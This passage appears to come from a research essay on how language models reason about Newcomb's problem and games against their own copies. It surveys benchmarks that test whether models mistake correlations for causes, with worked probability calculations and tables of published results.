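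This can provide a causal reason for one-boxing. Aaronson argues in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, much as Neal does, that someone facing a good enough predictor might be the predictor's own simulation. This is speculative for a person, but for a model the simulation could be an ordinary test run. Suppose the predictor runs the model once beforehand, the model can't tell that run from the real choice, and it cares only about the real payout. There is then a probability of one half that its present choice determines what goes into the closed box. With the usual prizes, one-boxing gains an expected $500,000 and costs an expected $500, so CDT recommends it.

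This argument didn't apply to Kimi's games, because both copies were players, neither was a trial run for the other, and neither received the other's output.

Two runs of the same prompt can end differently, because a model normally assigns a probability to each possible next word and picks among them at random. Kimi's runs must have differed during training, because when all 16 attempts agree, they get the same grade and the training has nothing to reinforce. At step 35, Kimi wrote that even with sampling, the copies would converge to "the same probabilistic choice". The copies would have the same probability of cooperating, but they could still make different choices.

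If Kimi cooperates 75% of the time, two runs match in 62.5% of cases. But if Kimi knows the 75% figure, its own choice gives it no evidence about the copy's choice, because the copy cooperates with probability 75% whether Kimi cooperates or defects. EDT therefore recommends defecting, just as CDT does. The grades within a group of attempts reflect the same lack of correlation.

When Kimi doesn't know its own rate, its choice is a clue to it. Let μ be the average of the rates Kimi considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and let v be their variance. Cooperating raises the probability that the copy cooperates, compared with defecting, by

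r = v / (μ(1 − μ)).

With the payoffs in the table, the evidentialist's advantage from cooperating is 2r − 1, so cooperating is better only if r exceeds one half. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor fills the closed box according to a single rerun, the advantage of one-boxing is rB − A. The next table compares the two for a model whose average estimate of its own rate is 50%.

| What the model believes about its rate | r | Advantage of cooperating | Advantage of one-boxing, usual prizes |
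|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 0 | −1 point | −$1,000 |
| Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 1/3 | −0.33 points | +$332,333 |
| It is either 0% or 100% | 1 | +1 point | +$999,000 |

At the usual prizes, r needs to be only 0.001 for EDT to recommend one-boxing. A model is uncertain enough to reach that if it thinks it one-boxes about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Kimi's games require far more uncertainty because the gift is worth only twice what it costs.

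These cases also separate EDT from FDT, which usually agree about a dilemma against a copy. If FDT treats the copies' shared rate of cooperation as the choice, it recommends cooperating every time in the games with a 2-point reward, even for a model that knows its current rate, because two copies that cooperate with probability c expect c points each. Researchers could tell a model how often it has cooperated on a prompt and see whether it then defects. In the games with a 10-point reward, the best shared rate is about 56%, since copies gain more on average by sometimes making different choices. At least two commenters on the post disagreed with this reading of FDT and thought it would recommend defecting in Kimi's set-up.

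Developers can also remove the randomness by having the model always pick the most probable word, or by giving the predictor the numbers that determine the random picks. A rerun should then reproduce the choice, unless small differences between computers change it.

In at least one demonstration, one model played the predictor and another the chooser. Summify's *LLMs and Newcomb's Problem*, an automated summary of a Computerphile YouTube video, describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicting what Claude 3.5 Haiku would do when the closed box might hold $50. Haiku at first resisted treating the prompt as a real decision, but after some encouragement it took one box, as Sonnet had predicted. The summary is garbled in places, so some of these details may be wrong.

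A single correct forecast of one-boxing is weak evidence of skill, because a predictor that always forecast one box would have been right about every model in the polls of June 2025 and early 2026. A harder test would use prompts that lead the same model to different choices, such as the two wordings that made Fable 5 switch between one box and two. The predictor would be given each prompt but not the model's answer. To be accurate, its forecasts would have to change with the prompt, and the experimenter could measure how much more often it forecast one-boxing when the model took one box than when it took two.

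## Whether models infer causes from correlations

When Kimi wrote that it was "choosing for both" copies, it may have mistaken a correlation for a causal link. This explanation would be more plausible if language models often made the same mistake elsewhere. Greene and colleagues attribute most human one-boxing to a tacit habit of treating very strong correlations as causes. Researchers have tested models for similar errors using questions about pills, greenhouses and interest rates, where a model can't rely on familiarity with a famous puzzle. Three models from 2024 reported causal effects in data that contained no correlation. Newer models do much better on related tests, but it is less clear that they always do so by reasoning about causes.

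### A pill that makes no difference

In a contingency-judgement task, a person sees a series of cases. Each shows whether a possible cause was present and whether an outcome followed. The person then rates how effective the cause is, usually from 0 to 100. Suppose that 80 patients have the same illness:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Took the pill** | 45 | 15 | 75% |
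| **Did not take it** | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The standard measure of contingency is the difference between the two rates:

ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.

The correct rating is therefore zero. The pill can still look effective, because the 45 patients who took it and got better are by far the largest group. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a tendency to link frequent causes with frequent outcomes, and here both taking the pill and getting better are frequent.

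In Newcomb's problem, ΔP equals 2p − 1, where p is the predictor's accuracy, so it is 0.98 when the predictor is 99% accurate. A null-contingency task is more like Naito and Shirado's picker-wheel game, in which the wheel's result was unrelated to the choice.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 scenarios of this kind, running each scenario ten times. Each scenario listed between 20 and 100 patients, who recovered equally often with and without a treatment. In most scenarios, the model had to answer as a hospital doctor judging an experimental drug.

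| Model | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Ratings of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 11.4 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 19.7 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 23.7 | 20.5% |

GPT-4o-Mini typically rated a useless treatment above 50, the rating for "quite effective". Medical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the ratings. Some scenarios used real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, where prior knowledge could reasonably outweigh the data. But invented treatments for invented diseases got ratings at least as high.

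Carro and colleagues overstate their results when they say these support the view that models repeat causal language without understanding it. The treatment never worked, so the correct rating was always zero, and we don't know whether the models would have rated a real effect higher. Zero was also the lowest possible rating, so every error raised the average. A model choosing numbers at random would average about 50, and only GPT-4o-Mini did worse than that. The researchers also didn't prompt the models to reason step by step, and a model that has to give a rating straight after reading about 100 patients may have miscounted.

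Zero is also the right answer only if the patients who took the pill were otherwise similar to those who didn't. If sicker patients took it, equal recovery rates would suggest that the pill helped. People sometimes reason this way to defend a belief they already hold. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, when an outcome occurs without its supposed cause, people may assume that a hidden cause produced it and keep believing in the original one.

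No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with current models. A repeat would be useful, if only because a model that writes out its working should find the counting easy, which would make any ratings above zero harder to attribute to arithmetic errors.

### Real correlations without a causal effect

Newcomb's problem calls for a different skill, because there the correlation is real. Two benchmarks from 2023, Corr2Cause and CLadder, test this more directly.

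A Corr2Cause question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim, such as that A directly causes B. The answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every causal structure that fits the list. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) notes that the first 17 models tested scored close to random. Models trained on the questions did well, but they did worse on versions with renamed variables or paraphrased text.

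Recent models do far better. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, report F1 scores of 85.4 out of 100 for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-4-31B. F1 combines the share of true claims a model accepts with the share of its accepted claims that are true. Accuracy would be misleading, since a model that always answered "no" would be right 84.5% of the time. *Structured Thinking Matters* (May 2025) reported an F1 of only 48.3 for Qwen3, even with a method designed to help it. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Sun and colleagues' prompts explained a standard procedure for working out causal structure.

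In one run by Sun and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly rejected 61 of the 180 causal claims that followed from the correlations (34%) and wrongly accepted 27 of the 982 that didn't (about 3%). So its usual mistake was to miss a causal link that the correlations established, not to infer an unsupported one. Renaming the variables lowered its F1 by less than a point.

The CLadder benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about observing something, intervening to bring it about, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. GPT-4 originally scored 62%, or 70% with a special prompting method, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). Current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%.

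*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found a serious problem with those scores. Many questions about interventions give the probability of an outcome with and without some condition, then ask whether bringing about the condition would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer almost every time, whatever the causal structure. A model can therefore answer correctly by treating an association as a causal effect, the error the benchmark should catch.

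Inferring causation from correlation also fails in Newcomb's problem. People who take one box are far more likely to find the million, but making someone take one box wouldn't put the money there.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted the text that describes the causal structure, which formal causal reasoning requires, but the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers deleted probabilities that the answer depends on, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% using superficial features of the questions. Smaller models also seem to depend on familiar words. In *Caliper* (2026), replacing the variables' names with neutral labels lowered the average accuracy of five small open models on intervention questions from 61.8% to 54.2%.

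Clarke and colleagues conclude that models have probably seen CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain their results on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar questions. Every frontier model scored close to 50% there, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79%. If the frontier models had learned the same patterns as the random forest, they should have scored higher on CounterBench too. Whatever the explanation, a high CLadder score is poor evidence that a model can tell an association from a causal effect.

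### Letting models run experiments

A model that can intervene doesn't have to rely on correlations. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, put models in charge of simulated systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. In each system, the model had 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a repair. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random so that background knowledge would be unreliable. They also designed the systems so that a repair chosen from correlations alone would usually fail.

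GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the fault correctly in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Mistaking correlations for causes doesn't seem to be the main reason for these low rates. The table gives the share of systems that each model repaired, whether or not it also explained the fault.

| What made the system difficult | Opus 5.5 | Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
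|---|---|---|---|
| Something correlated with the output looks like its cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |

The models did far better when correlations were misleading than when there were two faults at once. Chen and colleagues traced the experiments and found that the strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. Models almost always recommended a working repair once they had tried it.

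On simpler questions in the same benchmark, where the prompt specifies which causal effect to investigate, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 100% and Opus 5.5 scored 98%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62%, although it was the best at repairs. Its low score was probably due to the software that organised the models' work on these questions. On a related set of tasks, Astra scored 41% with that software and 77% with a simpler version. The 62% is therefore not a reliable measure of how well Astra understands causes.

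Some models also recognise that a correlation is misleading, for example because of a hidden common cause, but still conclude that the causal claim is probably true. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call this the detection–correction gap in *CausalT5k*, a benchmark of 5,147 cases. Shafir and Tversky's quasi-magical thinkers show much the same inconsistency. Some cases in the benchmark give sound evidence for a causal claim, and others contain a trap such as a hidden common cause. Including both kinds catches models that have merely learned to object that correlation isn't causation.

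### People and models on the same questions

To compare models directly with people, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked more than 20 models to make the same 11 judgements that 48 students had made in an earlier experiment (*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*). Each question described two causes of one effect, for example in the economy or the weather. The prompts gave no base rates, so no single number was correct, but some patterns of answers make more sense than others.

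If the two causes are independent and nobody knows whether the effect occurred, learning that one cause is present shouldn't change the estimate of how likely the other is. People often raised that estimate, as though the causes tended to occur together, but most models didn't.

Two causes that don't influence each other still become correlated once their shared effect is known to have occurred. Suppose each cause is present half the time and always produces the effect, and nothing else produces it. If the effect occurred and the second cause was absent, the first must have been present. If the second was present, the probability of the first is 50%. Learning whether the second cause was present should therefore shift the estimate for the first by 50 percentage points, a pattern psychologists call explaining away. The students' estimates shifted by only about 10 points, while most models'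 estimates shifted much more.

In explaining away, as in Newcomb's problem, one fact is evidence about another without affecting it. The models handled the evidence well. But the experiment didn't include questions about what would happen to one cause if someone switched the other on, so it doesn't show that the models would distinguish evidence from influence.

The human error may also be smaller than it looks. Dettki and colleagues print an example prompt in which both causes "can independently bring about" the effect. Strictly, this means that either cause can produce the effect alone. It doesn't rule out that the two tend to occur together, so a student who suspected that they do was not contradicting the text.

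More generally, Dettki and colleagues found that most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones, whereas people left more room for unmentioned factors. The prompts didn't specify which approach was appropriate. Ninan's doubt about Newcomb's problem is likewise a suspicion that the stated account leaves something out. If models read such accounts more literally than people do, they should be less prone to this doubt, and Ninan's explanation of one-boxing would fit them less well.

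### Accepting a stated causal premise

To respect a stipulation that one thing does not cause another, a model has to reason from what the text states, even where it would otherwise assume something else. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested this ability with short prompts that told a model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about a further effect. Random guessing would score 50%.

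| The premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with common knowledge | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts common knowledge | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain promote cactus growth? | about 50% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and GPT-5 in thinking mode, both over a year old. Training GPT-4o on 160 similar examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90%, but barely helped when the premise contradicted common knowledge.

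The models apparently couldn't set aside what they already knew, which is also how Yamin and colleagues interpret the results. They suspect that companies' training for factual accuracy makes this harder. When they trained small models from scratch and included hypothetical premises in the initial training, accuracy came close to 100%, so the difficulty isn't built into this kind of model.

But some of the errors may come from the questions. A model could accept the premise that rain makes deserts expand and still answer that heavy rain rots cacti, because the premise doesn't rule out rain's other effects. One version of the prompt also told models to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which may have encouraged them to use outside knowledge. A score near 50% could partly reflect uncertainty about which facts the premise was supposed to replace.

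All of these premises assert a causal link, whereas Newcomb's problem stipulates that there is none. That stipulation also agrees with the common knowledge that a choice made today can't change what someone sealed in a box yesterday, so the condition in which models scored at least 90% may be the better comparison. If a model has trouble with the stipulation, the predictor's astonishing record is a more likely cause than anything the model has learned about boxes.

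### How far the results carry over

Most of these tests require a model to infer the causal structure from data or a list of correlations, whereas Newcomb's problem states it. CLadder is closer to Newcomb's problem because it provides both the causal structure and the numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) treats this as a limitation, because a model never has to judge whether the evidence justifies a causal claim. It is an advantage for studying Newcomb's problem, but the shortcuts in CLadder's questions largely cancel it. Fable 5's score on DTBench is still the best evidence on this point.

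These tests also differ from Newcomb's problem in the strength of the correlation. In Corr2Cause questions, two variables correlate to an unspecified degree, and in Carro's scenarios the correlation is zero. A model could do well on both tests and still treat a record of 2 million correct predictions as a sign of influence.

Finally, the models in these tests judge the effects of pills and rain, not of their own choices. In Newcomb's problem, the common cause of the prediction and the choice may be the chooser's own way of deciding. The smoking lesion problem is closer to an ordinary medical question, but Neal points out that even a lesion could lead a person to smoke by influencing which decision theory they follow. A model that easily spots a hidden common cause in a story about patients might miss it when the common cause is the model's own reasoning.

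A contingency task could fill much of this gap. The prompt would describe 100 one-boxers, 99 of whom found the million, and 100 two-boxers, one of whom did. It would also say that someone sealed every box the day before and that no choice could change the contents. The model would then rate, from 0 to 100, how much taking one box causes the million to be there. A model that accepts the stipulation should answer 0, while one that treats the correlation as causal should answer about 98. Because the model has no choice to make and no prize to win, an evidentialist and a causalist who both accept the stipulation would give the same rating.
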